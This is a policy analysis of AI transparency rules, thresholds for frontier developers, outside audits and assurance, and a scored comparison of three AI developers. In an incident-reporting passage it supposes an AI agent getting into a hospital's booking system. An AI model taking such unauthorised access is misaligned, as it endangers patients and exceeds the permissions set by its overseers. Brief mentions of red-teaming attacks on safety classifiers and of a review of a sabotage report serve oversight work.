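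A list of required topics for each type of model would work better than letting AI developers decide for themselves which topics are material. Midjourney, which makes images, should report on faked photographs and sexual images but has little to report on biological weapons. Such a list would also have stopped some companies from getting full marks in the White House study for labelling images and sound they did not generate. The developer of a general-purpose model should not be able to declare hacking or weapons immaterial without testing for them.

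### Thresholds in AI law

California, New York and Illinois have adopted almost identical tiers. California's law is reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. New York's is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), cited here in a version from before its final passage. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

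| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of each new model's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
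| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face fines for breaking these rules | No | Yes |

The laws count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The basic facts in the first row are the developer's website and contact method, plus the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. A smaller frontier developer can therefore comply by publishing a system card that contains no safety tests.

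California allows 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's law and parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois does not require large developers to have a framework until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only Illinois requires large developers to pay for a yearly outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

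The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In the other two states, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the publicity would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine.

Lawmakers changed the thresholds during negotiations. According to the California State Assembly, the revenue limit in SB 53 rose from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents. New York's original law counted a company as a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced this test with California's revenue limit. A start-up with no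 revenue that spends $200 million on this computing power would have been a large developer under the original test but is not under the new one.

The European Union's AI Act classifies models rather than companies. It presumes that a model trained with at least 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", the potential to do large-scale harm. The European Commission says that only providers of such models need the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Act's preamble calls for simplified ways for small companies and start-ups to comply, and smaller signatories of the Code may ask the Commission's AI Office for support. A small provider of a model with systemic risk must still assess and reduce that risk, whereas the American laws exempt small developers from most requirements.

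### Compulsory for one developer and voluntary for another

These tiers change what readers can infer from whether a developer publishes a safety framework. A framework from a large frontier developer shows that the company has obeyed the law, and a missing one suggests a violation. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million publishes the same framework voluntarily. It may do so out of real commitment or to impress customers, but a missing framework is only weak evidence about the company.

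When the law requires more disclosure from large developers, an index that counts documents will show a size effect that the law created. Suppose the index has 20 questions, and the law requires only large developers to publish answers to eight of them. A large developer answers those eight and six of the other 12. A small developer chooses to answer three of the eight and also answers six of the other 12. They score 70% and 45%, although they do equally well on the 12 questions that are voluntary for both.

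Marking each answer as compulsory or voluntary for that company and publishing the two subtotals would be better than removing the eight questions, which would hide the fact that the public knows more about the large developer. The large developer would have 8 of 8 compulsory answers and 6 of 12 voluntary ones, while the small one would have 9 of 20 voluntary answers. Readers could then see that the 25-point gap comes entirely from questions that only the large developer is legally required to answer.

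Comparisons over time need the same care. The 2025 transparency index assessed developers before SB 53 applied, so if large developers gain points in a later edition for publishing risk assessments, the law will explain part of the gain. A company can also change tier without changing its conduct. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that grew from $100 million to $1.4 billion, as fast as Anthropic did in the year to mid-2026, would count as smaller until the following January.

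### One questionnaire for everyone

By contrast, the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process uses the same questions for every organisation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched it in February 2025 after work under the Japanese and Italian presidencies of the G7, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations that develop, provide or use advanced AI can take part voluntarily, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. One aim is to let readers compare how organisations manage risk, but being listed does not mean an organisation has been certified, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes.

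The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists 19 organisations in the first round, and Observatorio Global UDLAP gives a total of 24 that had reported by late 2025. Participants ranged from very small firms to some of the largest developers. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, as well as advisory, research and educational institutions.

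The OECD's analysis of the first round found that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, particularly in assessing risks to society. Few organisations apart from some large firms used tools that mark content as AI-generated, such as watermarks. But the analysis is based on what organisations wrote about themselves, so it cannot separate better practice from better reporting. Some of the difference also comes from the kind of organisation. For example, an advisory firm that uses another company's model has no image generator to watermark and cannot test how the developer trained the model.

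The answers are also hard to score because respondents describe their work in their own words. Observatorio Global UDLAP considers this flexibility one of the framework's greatest strengths but also sees limits in it. A consultancy can explain in two paragraphs how it chooses its suppliers, and OpenAI can describe a testing programme in ten pages, but no common scale fits both answers.

Version 2.0 followed in June 2026, with a simpler interface and a streamlined process that the OECD (2026) expects to help small and medium-sized companies in particular. Every developer uses the same shorter form, which reduces the minimum work needed to take part without splitting respondents into tiers. But a form short enough for a ten-person firm may require too little of a company with a billion users. According to the launch announcement, the OECD's next analysis will use reports received by 1 September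 2026.

### Revenue, compute or capability

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, recommend choosing a threshold by its purpose. Revenue or headcount is suitable if the aim is to protect start-ups, and tests of what a model can do are suitable if the aim is to prevent misuse. They also ask when a developer can know its tier and whether outsiders can check it:

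| Threshold | When the developer knows its tier | Can outsiders check it? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | After the end of the year | Yes, if it publishes audited accounts | A small company with a dangerous model |
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through the owners of the data centres | A capable model that took little compute |
| Capability tests | After training | Yes, if they have access to the model | Dangers that nobody tests for |
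| Number of users | After release | Often not, especially for downloadable models | Harm by a single user |

Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size, because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its R1 model, which attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, builds on an earlier model called V3. DeepSeek said that V3 uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to process each token and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six calculations per parameter and token:

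6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold in the American laws and a third of the European one. It leaves out the further training that turned V3 into R1, which probably took much less compute. SB 53's compute threshold would therefore have excluded R1 even if DeepSeek had earned billions of dollars. The EU's rules are more flexible, since regulators can also consider a model's test results or number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to models below the threshold.

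A fixed compute threshold will also become less suitable over time. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 calculations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the laws will probably cover smaller companies. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, and some of those models will stay below the threshold.

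California's SB 53 aims to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also states that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A state department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

Capability is the best of the four thresholds for deciding what to ask about dangerous models, because it is closest to the harm. But it is a poor starting point, because a developer learns a model's capabilities only after training and may prefer not to test them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York policy on AI that let companies decide whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing is breaking the rule or falls outside it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest using compute, if at all, as a simple first filter to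 find models that deserve a closer look. Revenue then has the narrower use of deciding how much help and time a developer gets.

### A common core with modules for particular risks

The single questionnaire and the tiers can be combined. Every developer would answer a short core, as small companies do with VSME's basic module, and a risk would trigger each further module, whatever the company's size. The core could ask which dangerous capabilities the developer tested for, what it found, what it did not test and why, who can stop a release and how many serious incidents it detected. Four modules might look like this:

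| Module | Trigger | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | A screening test finds dangerous skills | How did outsiders test the safeguards? |
| Internal use | The developer uses advanced models for its own AI research | What share of changes to the training process do human experts review? |
| Wide use | The number of users passes a set level | How many incidents did the developer detect per million users? |
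| Downloadable models | Anyone can download the model | How easily can users remove its safeguards? |

The question about internal use comes from the disclosures Charnock and colleagues propose. They also suggest reporting new benchmark results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The same timetable could apply to the whole module.

A developer with 60 staff and a model that is good at hacking would have to complete the first module, while a much larger company that only makes a translation tool would not. This is the main advantage over the American tiers, but it puts the fixed cost of testing back on small developers. To reduce that burden without dropping the question, a government institute could run the test for free, or a small developer could have more time to write up the results.

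Developers could also avoid the triggers by skipping the screening test. One solution is to treat any untested model above a compute threshold as if it had failed. A developer with a harmless model would then have a reason to test it, because passing would spare the developer the longer module. A compute threshold would still miss efficient models such as DeepSeek's, so outside testers would also have to screen some models below it.

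Index makers would need to score the core and the modules separately. Suppose the core has ten questions and the weapons and hacking module has eight. Developer A answers eight core questions and triggers no module. Developer B answers nine core questions and four in the module. A single score would rank B lower, at 72% (13 of 18) to A's 80%, even though B answers more core questions. With separate scores, B leads A on the core by 90% to 80%, and its 50% on weapons and hacking can be compared with the scores of other developers whose models have similar skills.

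## Checking whether disclosures are true

A developer that answers every question in an index may still have answered some wrongly, and the index's publisher may never find out. In its 2026 safety index, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Companies that report on sustainability have for years paid outsiders to check their figures, and researchers have studied how much those checks help.

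### Who checks sustainability reports

Assurance involves a company that prepares a report, a practitioner who checks it and the people who rely on it. The practitioner compares the report with criteria such as a reporting standard, collects evidence and writes a formal conclusion. Private advice on how to prepare for such a check is not assurance, because nobody outside the company relies on it.

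*Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), from the International Federation of Accountants, covers about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. In 2024, 75% of them obtained assurance on at least some of their sustainability information, up from 73% a year earlier. Audit firms carried out 59% of this work worldwide but only 32% in the United States, where engineering and consulting firms have traditionally done most of it.

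Most of these companies bought limited assurance, in which the practitioner concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the report is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion that the report follows the criteria in all material respects, as an auditor does for a company's accounts.

Two limited assurance conclusions can rest on very different amounts of work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) describes limited assurance as a range, from just above the point where a check adds any meaningful confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Using a large audit firm does not guarantee reasonable assurance, the higher level. In 2021, 97% of audit firms' engagements gave limited assurance, compared with 58% of those by other providers,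 according to IFAC's *Deep Dive Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023).

ISSA 5000, the board's new standard for this work, takes effect on 15 December 2026. Accountants and other practitioners can use it if they follow an international code of ethics and their firm has a suitable system of quality management. Each country decides whether to make it compulsory and for which companies. Australia adopted its own version in January 2025, according to its standard-setter (AUASB, 2025).

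ISSA 5000 covers only sustainability information. Practitioners will keep using an older general standard, ISAE 3000, for most other subjects outside financial accounts, according to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025). An accounting firm checking an AI developer's safety report would therefore probably use ISAE 3000.

### Following one figure to its source

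The IAASB's guide illustrates the work with a company's water use. To add numbers to its example, suppose a factory normally uses 2 litres of water per unit. It made 50 million units this year, so the practitioner expects about 100 million litres, but the company reports 80 million. The practitioner asks why, and managers say they repaired leaks and fitted low-flow equipment.

For limited assurance, the practitioner considers this answer and decides whether to look further, perhaps at the repair invoices. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must obtain evidence for the answer and may also add up the water company's bills. Suppose the bills total 96 million litres. The repairs were real but saved only 4 million litres, and the company left one of its meters out of the total it reported. A practitioner doing a limited check that ended with the repair invoices would have missed this.

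The practitioner then asks the company to correct the figure. If the company refuses, the practitioner judges whether the error is large enough to matter to readers ("material") and, if so, reflects it in the conclusion. If the bills are missing and no other evidence can replace them, the practitioner can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

An AI developer's figures have source records too. To check a claim that safeguards blocked 97% of 1,000 harmful requests, a practitioner would need the full log of requests and answers. The practitioner would confirm that the log came from the version on sale, reread a sample of the answers and recount the total. The practitioner would also need to look for tests that the developer left out. If the developer ran the test five times and published only the best result, the 97% would match the log and still mislead readers.

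Practitioners also need suitable criteria before they start, and the IAASB says these must produce information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Developers have no agreed definition of a "blocked" request, so one may count a partly helpful answer as blocked while another counts it as a failure. A practitioner could confirm that each developer applied its own definition correctly, but the developers' figures would still not be comparable.

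Knowledge of the subject matters as much as skill in checking records. In another of the IAASB's examples, a mining company reports on its contribution to the United Nations' development goals but leaves out the goal on marine life. A practitioner who doesn't know that the company's production could contaminate water may not ask why. Similarly, someone who knows accounting but not AI might confirm every number in a system card without noticing that the card reports no test of hacking ability.

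### Accuracy or only credibility

In *Carbon Accounting Quality*, Brandon Gipper, Fiona Sequeira and Shawn Shi examined whether assurance makes carbon figures more accurate. They used each company's industry and production to estimate its emissions, then measured how far its reported emissions were from that estimate. Assurance improved the quality of the figures by 26% for direct emissions and 34% for emissions from purchased energy, according to Gelfand (2024) in *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention*.

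This measure is imperfect, because a company with unusually clean factories would be far from its estimate even if its figures were correct. Companies also chose whether to buy assurance, so careful companies might have bought it more often. But the improvement appeared only for the type of emissions the practitioner had checked, and it was larger when the check was more thorough. A general habit of careful reporting would not easily explain that pattern. The researchers also found an effect in 42 other countries, and it was larger where the law required assurance, as in France, Italy and Spain.

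Michelon, Patten and Romi (2018), in *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices*, are more sceptical. They read 1,200 sustainability reports that large American companies published from 2010 to 2014 and looked for restatements (corrections or updates to figures from earlier reports). Of these reports, 177 had at least one restatement, and 116 of those corrected an error. Companies with assurance were more likely to restate.

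This could mean that practitioners find mistakes, but some restatements changed a figure by as little as 0.02%. Michelon and colleagues suggest that practitioners may publicise such trivial corrections to persuade companies that their reports need checking. In support, they found that restatements were associated with a rise in the number of new clients, and that trivial restatements were associated with assurance by consultants but not by accountants.

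The two explanations are compatible, since practitioners can find real errors and also advertise small ones. Bentley‐Goode, Simnett and colleagues (2025), in *Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting*, found more changes and restatements across 32 countries when accounting firms provided the assurance than when other practitioners did. These counts are hard to interpret because a company that never corrects its figures may have perfect records or may never have looked for mistakes. The carbon study gives stronger evidence of accuracy because it compares the figures with something outside the report.

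Having its figures checked can also make a company look worse in a comparison. *On the importance of assurance in carbon accounting* found that companies with assurance reported 9.5% higher emissions relative to their size than similar companies without it. Heavy polluters may be more likely to buy assurance, but companies without it may also be understating their emissions. If so, an index that uses the reported figures unadjusted penalises the companies that had theirs checked.

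### Who chooses and pays the checker

Practitioners usually work for the company they check and hope that it will hire them again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when this changes. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire an environmental auditor every year. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but some paid only 10,000 to 15,000 (roughly $200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking and analysing the required measurements, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

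The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. Half continued as before. For the other half, they changed four things:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work;
- they sent engineers unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

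Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the factory was not paying them. Factories also polluted less under the new rules, and the largest cuts came from those that had polluted most.

This is stronger evidence than the carbon studies because the groups were assigned at random, but the researchers introduced the four changes together and cannot say how much each contributed. The result also comes from a single heavily industrial state with a badly corrupted audit market. Still, it is a good reason to ask who selected and paid the people who tested an AI model. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked developers to declare any financial, governance or commercial ties with each outside evaluator, which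 reveals conflicts of interest but does not remove them.

### Five kinds of check on AI developers

Outside checks on AI developers range from finding a sentence on a website to working inside the company:

| Check | What the checker can see | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a public document | The developer's own pages | The 2025 transparency index | A false statement |
| Test the released model | The model's answers | Artificial Analysis's factual questions | What happens inside the company |
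| Test before release | An unreleased model or safeguard | Government attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers | Later changes |
| Review the developer's own claims or framework | Internal documents and staff answers | METR's questions about Anthropic's sabotage report | Promises too vague to check |
| Test or audit inside the company | Internal systems and records | David Rein's work at Anthropic | Anything outside the agreed scope |

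Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index checked whether a company had disclosed each item, but without access to the records behind the company's statements. A point in such an index shows only that the company made the claim. A developer that reported having 40 experts test its model would get the same point if the true number were four.

Outsiders can ask a released model questions without the developer's help, as Artificial Analysis did, so a company with a small communications team is at no disadvantage. Repeating a developer's published test is harder, because the developer may have used different instructions, settings or model versions.

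Chance can also cause a gap between a developer's reported result and an outside test. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 97% of 200 harmful requests, and outsiders who repeat the test with another 200 find that it refused 93%. If the true refusal rate were the same in both tests, a gap of at least 4 points would still occur about 7% of the time. With 2,000 requests in each test, the same gap would be almost impossible by chance. The outsiders could then conclude that something differed between the tests, but they would still need the developer's settings to find out what.

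Government testers who attack an unreleased classifier can find a weakness before it reaches the public. Their results apply only to the version they tested, so a developer should state which version it released and how it differs from the tested one. A developer can also limit the time or tools that testers get, so "outside experts tested the model" could mean an afternoon of testing or three months.

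A reviewer with internal materials, as METR had for Anthropic's sabotage report, can compare a developer's conclusion with the evidence for it, though the developer still chooses that evidence. Reviewing a whole safety framework is harder. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve they scored use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it difficult to tell whether a developer has kept its word. For example, a reviewer can test a promise to delay a model if attackers get past its safeguards in more than 5% of attempts, but has only the developer's opinion to go on if the threshold is "unacceptable" risk.

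Some frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have released, so a reviewer would also need information about those companies. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for involving internal auditors, which means an outside reviewer may find little earlier checking to build on.

Rein found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal systems while working inside the company, and they could not have been found by searching public documents or testing a released chatbot. But he tested only particular systems. A full audit would also compare the developer's records with its published statements, including those on staffing, incidents and who approved each release.

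These examples come mostly from the leading developers, which have the staff to host testers and whose models attract the most interest from governments. A small developer may have no outside review because nobody has offered one.

### Audits required by law

Illinois requires large frontier developers to pay for a yearly outside audit, while California and New York rely on published documents, incident reports and fines.

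California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The rule may even discourage precise promises, since it is easier to show that a developer exceeded a 5% limit than that it failed to act "as appropriate." An index can counter this by giving more credit for promises that an outsider could test, as SaferAI's scoring partly does.

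If a developer can both pay its auditor and replace one it dislikes, the Illinois requirement creates the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied. In Gujarat, auditors already needed qualifications, could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, yet almost a third of readings were false. Repeating a random share of the audit work would be a stronger safeguard than adding another qualification.

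Some developers have gone further than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with a commitment to third-party audits and recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta set up audits of their own. A commitment to an audit should earn less credit than a completed audit with published findings.

### Incidents as a test of self-reporting

When an incident affects another organisation, outsiders have an unusual chance to check the developer's account, because that organisation has its own records. Outsiders can compare the two accounts of what happened and when each side knew.

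Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's booking system on 1 March. The developer notices on 3 March, tells the hospital on 20 March and publishes a statement on 1 April. The statement may be accurate in every detail, yet the hospital spent 17 days without information that could have helped it protect patients. An index that scores developers only on whether they publish incident reports would give this one full marks. A better indicator would record all four dates and who supplied them.

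The hospital's logs might also show that the access began on 20 February. In that case, either the developer's monitoring missed nine days of access or its report left them out. Either finding would lower confidence in the developer's other incident counts, including those that no victim could check.

Large developers are more exposed to this test because their models reach more organisations. A small developer could leave the same share of incidents unreported without any victim having logs good enough to reveal it. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence for a small developer than for a large one, even if their reporting is equally honest.

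### What checks cost small developers

Surveys of assurance mostly cover large companies. In Gelfand's account, the share of sustainability reports with assurance among large American companies in the S&P 500 rose from 16% in 2010 to 46% in 2020. An audit is a fixed cost, like writing a safety report. If it costs $500,000, that is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 0.25% for one that takes in $200 million.

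Giving extra credit for audits would therefore add a new size bias to an index, but leaving them out would ignore the best evidence available. Reducing the cost of audits makes more sense.

Small developers could share an auditor. Much of the work is the same for each of them, such as designing tests, writing software and learning how AI companies keep records. If this preparation costs $300,000 and each audit then costs $50,000, a developer that hires its own auditor would pay $350,000, while ten developers sharing one would pay $80,000 each. The shared auditor would need strict confidentiality rules because it would see the secrets of competing companies.

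Auditing a random sample of developers would lower the cost further. If a regulator oversees 20 developers and audits four at random each year, at $500,000 each, the audits would cost $2 million a year instead of the $10 million needed to audit all 20. Each developer would have a one-in-five chance of an audit in any year and a 67% chance of at least one in five years, so false reporting would be risky even in years without an audit.

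The developers could pay into a pool for audits in proportion to revenue. If five of them have revenue of $10 billion each and 15 have $200 million each, raising about $2 million a year would require about $377,000 from each large developer and $7,500 from each small one. The regulator would choose the auditors and pay them from the pool, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Checking the same percentage of claims at every developer would be unfair in a less obvious way. Suppose 30% of the claims at two developers are false. The small one has made 10 claims and the large one 50, and the auditor checks a random 20% of each:

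| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 50 |
| False claims | 3 | 15 |
| Claims checked | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of finding at least one false claim | 53% | 98% |

The auditor would almost certainly catch the large developer but would miss the small one nearly half the time. If the auditor checked five of the small developer's claims instead of two, the chance of catching it would rise to 92%. Auditors therefore need to check a larger share of a small developer's claims, though this is still less work than auditing a large developer.

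Public testing is the cheapest way for a developer to have its disclosures checked. A government institute or university can test a released model at its own expense, and anyone with enough computing power can test a model that is free to download. This works well for checking claims about how a model responds to dangerous requests, but claims about a developer's internal practices would still need an audit.

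### Showing verified and unverified claims

An AI index should show the result of each verification check beside the developer's score. Under ISSA 5000, a practitioner can give reasonable assurance on some figures in a report and limited assurance on others, and the IAASB stresses that readers must be able to tell which figures received which level. An AI index could likewise label each claim with the level of assurance it received.

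In this example, an auditor has checked a random selection of claims by two developers on an index with 20 questions:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 16 | 10 |
| Checked and confirmed | 8 | 5 |
| Checked and found false | 1 | 0 |
| Not checked | 7 | 5 |
| No answer | 4 | 10 |

The large developer answered 80% of the questions, and the small developer answered 50%. Confirmed answers covered 40% of the questions for the large developer and 25% for the small one. But all five of the small developer's checked answers were correct, compared with eight of nine for the large developer. These figures measure different things, and combining them into a single total would hide the large developer's false claim.

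Even if a check finds five of the small developer's ten answers correct, some of the other five may be false. If three of the ten were false, a random check of five would miss all three about 8% of the time. If the developer chose which answers were checked, the result would be almost no evidence about the rest. The index should therefore state who selected the claims, who paid for the check and which records the checker saw.

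An index should record unchecked answers separately and not count them as false. Otherwise a small developer would lose points because no auditor had visited. An answer that an auditor finds false should be penalized more than a blank answer. If the penalties were the same, a developer would risk nothing by guessing which answer would score well.

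## A worked comparison of three developers

Google, AI21 Labs and Mistral differ in size and in how they dealt with the 2025 transparency index. Comparing them takes six steps: choosing the safety items, noting who compiled the evidence, sorting the answers by kind, finding out which claims an outsider has checked, adding each developer's size and reach, and recalculating the scores under other reasonable rules.

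### The models compared

The index describes flagship models of mid-2025, namely Google's Gemini 2.5, AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6 and Mistral's Mistral Medium 3, as Stanford CRFM lists them. The oldest of the Jamba 1.6 evidence goes back to spring, since Artificial Analysis' *Jamba 1.6 Large* gives that model's release date as 6 March 2025. All three developers have released newer models and published something about them:

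- Google (2026) has a summary of the data used to train Gemini 3 Pro. It gives the amount of audio and video only in broad bands, the highest being more than a million hours.
- Mistral has a similar summary for Ministral 3 3B, a small model from December 2025. A Dublin research group assessed the summary in August 2026, after Mistral had updated it in July, according to AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026).
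- AI21 Labs released Jamba2 with a model card that leaves out some technical settings and without a datasheet describing its training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires training-data summaries of this kind, so the two summaries are weak evidence that Google or Mistral has become more open by choice. In mid-2025 Mistral said on its help pages that it did not communicate about its training data at all. These later documents deal with training data and general documentation, so none of them updates the safety comparison.

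The date matters because rankings change quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, AI21 Labs ranked second-to-last in 2023 and first in 2025 among the six companies that the index scored every year.

### Step 1: Choose the safety items

Three groups of indicators in the index deal directly with safety: five on risks, five on safeguards (which the index calls model mitigations) and seven on monitoring after release. The percentages Wan and colleagues published for these groups imply about 11 of 17 points for AI21 Labs, 6 for Google and 4 for Mistral. The item scores in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* and *Google Transparency Report* confirm the totals for AI21 Labs and Google. "Says none" means the company earned the point by disclosing that it has no such measure.

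| Item | AI21 Labs | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | Yes | Yes |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | Yes | No |
| Code and prompts for those tests | No | No |
| Outside testers before release, and their terms | No | No |
| Number and kind of testers under contract | Yes | No |
| Safeguards trained into the model | Yes | Yes |
| Which risk each safeguard addresses | Yes | No |
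| Test results with and without the safeguards | No | No |
| Code and prompts for those results | No | No |
| Protection against theft of the model | Says none | Yes |
| Bug bounty | Says none | Yes |
| Process for outsiders to report flaws | Says none | Yes |
| Policy on legal action against good-faith researchers | Says none | No |
| Handling of security incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Handling of misuse incidents | Yes | No |
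| Work with governments on evaluation | No | No |
| Summary of user feedback | No | No |
| Points | 11 | 6 |

Mistral's score of 4 is an estimate from the published percentages, not a count of items, so its result is a range wherever a later step depends on which four points it earned.

The list could reasonably include other indicators, such as the one on risk thresholds, which belongs to a group about releasing models. AI21 Labs and Google both earned that point, so adding it would not change the gap between them. But a yes/no score leaves out how much their answers differed. Google described several dangerous capability levels, earlier alert levels and what it might do when a model reaches one. AI21 Labs pointed to a scale from 1 to 10 for judging bad answers, with 5 as the highest score it aims to allow.

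The item on risk test results also doesn't show when developers published them. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published the model card weeks after the model, and that one expert on AI governance called it "meager". The index's scorers withheld the point because Google gave precise results for only four of the ten risks it listed, not because the card was late.

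### Step 2: Note who compiled the evidence

Google and AI21 Labs wrote their own reports, in which they could add unpublished facts, while the index team searched for Mistral's answers.

Two items outside the safety groups illustrate the difference. The first covers which user data a developer trains on. AI21 Labs earned the point by stating in one sentence that it uses data from its writing assistant Wordtune with users' permission. For Mistral, the team found a long passage in the terms of service that allows training on conversations of users on certain plans who have not opted out. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives no point for this passage because it does not directly answer the question. The second item covers how users learn about this use of their data. AI21 Labs earned that point by saying that people see a link to its privacy policy when they sign up, and Mistral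 did not earn it.

An employee at Mistral could probably have written an acceptable answer from the same facts in a few minutes. Three more points on the safety items would have put Mistral ahead of Google, so Mistral may have ranked below Google partly because the report was missing.

AI21 Labs gained from writing a report for the index. The scorers note that its points for handling security and misuse incidents rest on its promise there to acknowledge any report of an incident within 72 hours. Its three admissions about monitoring (no bug bounty, no formal process for reporting flaws and no legal protection for researchers) may also have been hard to establish without the index report. Google's six points, by contrast, all seem to rest on policies and programmes that were already public.

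### Step 3: Sort the answers by kind

On this index, points need sorting as well as blanks, because a company can earn a point by saying that it did nothing.

| Kind of answer | AI21 Labs | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Point for describing its practice | 7 | 6 |
| Point for saying it has no such measure | 4 | 0 |
| No point: work done, required details unpublished | 3 | 7 |
| No point: unclear whether it did the work | 3 | 4 |

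Google's seven include the names of its outside testers, the number it hired and the identity of a government body that tested the model, all of which Google obviously knows. Google also said that it withholds the code and prompts for testing its safeguards for safety and security reasons. The four unclear cases include a comparison of the model with and without its safeguards. Google compared different versions of Gemini, which doesn't show how much the safeguards achieved.

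AI21 Labs has a similar gap. It published some results for the safeguards in Jamba 1.5 and said that the same process applied to 1.6, so readers cannot tell whether it repeated the tests on the newer model. It also did not publish the code and prompts for its risk tests, the terms for outside testers, or a summary of user complaints.

Of the four "says none" points, the one on theft is almost irrelevant to AI21 Labs because anyone can download Jamba. The other three concern measures that would be useful for any model. Rewarding an honest "no" gives companies a reason to disclose that they lack a measure.

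But it also means the total cannot measure safety. Developers can earn a point on 11 of the 17 items by disclosing that a measure, test or contract does not exist. A developer that trained no safeguards into its model, hired no testers, had no bug bounty and worked with no government could therefore score 11 by saying so, the same total that AI21 Labs earned.

Sorting Mistral's 13 missing points in the same way would require an account from the company. A customer choosing between the three developers could ask Mistral all 17 questions, ask Google which organisations tested its model, and ask AI21 Labs for the missing results on Jamba 1.6.

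### Step 4: Find out which claims an outsider has checked

The index's scorers did not test whether claims were true, but readers can still pick out those with some support outside the company:

| Evidence behind each point | AI21 Labs | Google |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tester published something that supports it | 2 | 0 |
| Anyone can look up the programme, policy or model | 1 | 3 |
| Only the company's word | 8 | 3 |

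AI21 Labs' first two points come from its work with Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI, two firms that test AI models. Enkrypt AI publishes a safety ranking with results for most of the risks that AI21 Labs listed, and both firms describe the collaboration on their websites. However, AI21 Labs chose both firms and paid them as consultants, which creates the same conflict of interest seen in environmental audits. Stanford CRFM also reports that the Haize Labs work does not seem to cover the same tests as the risk results.

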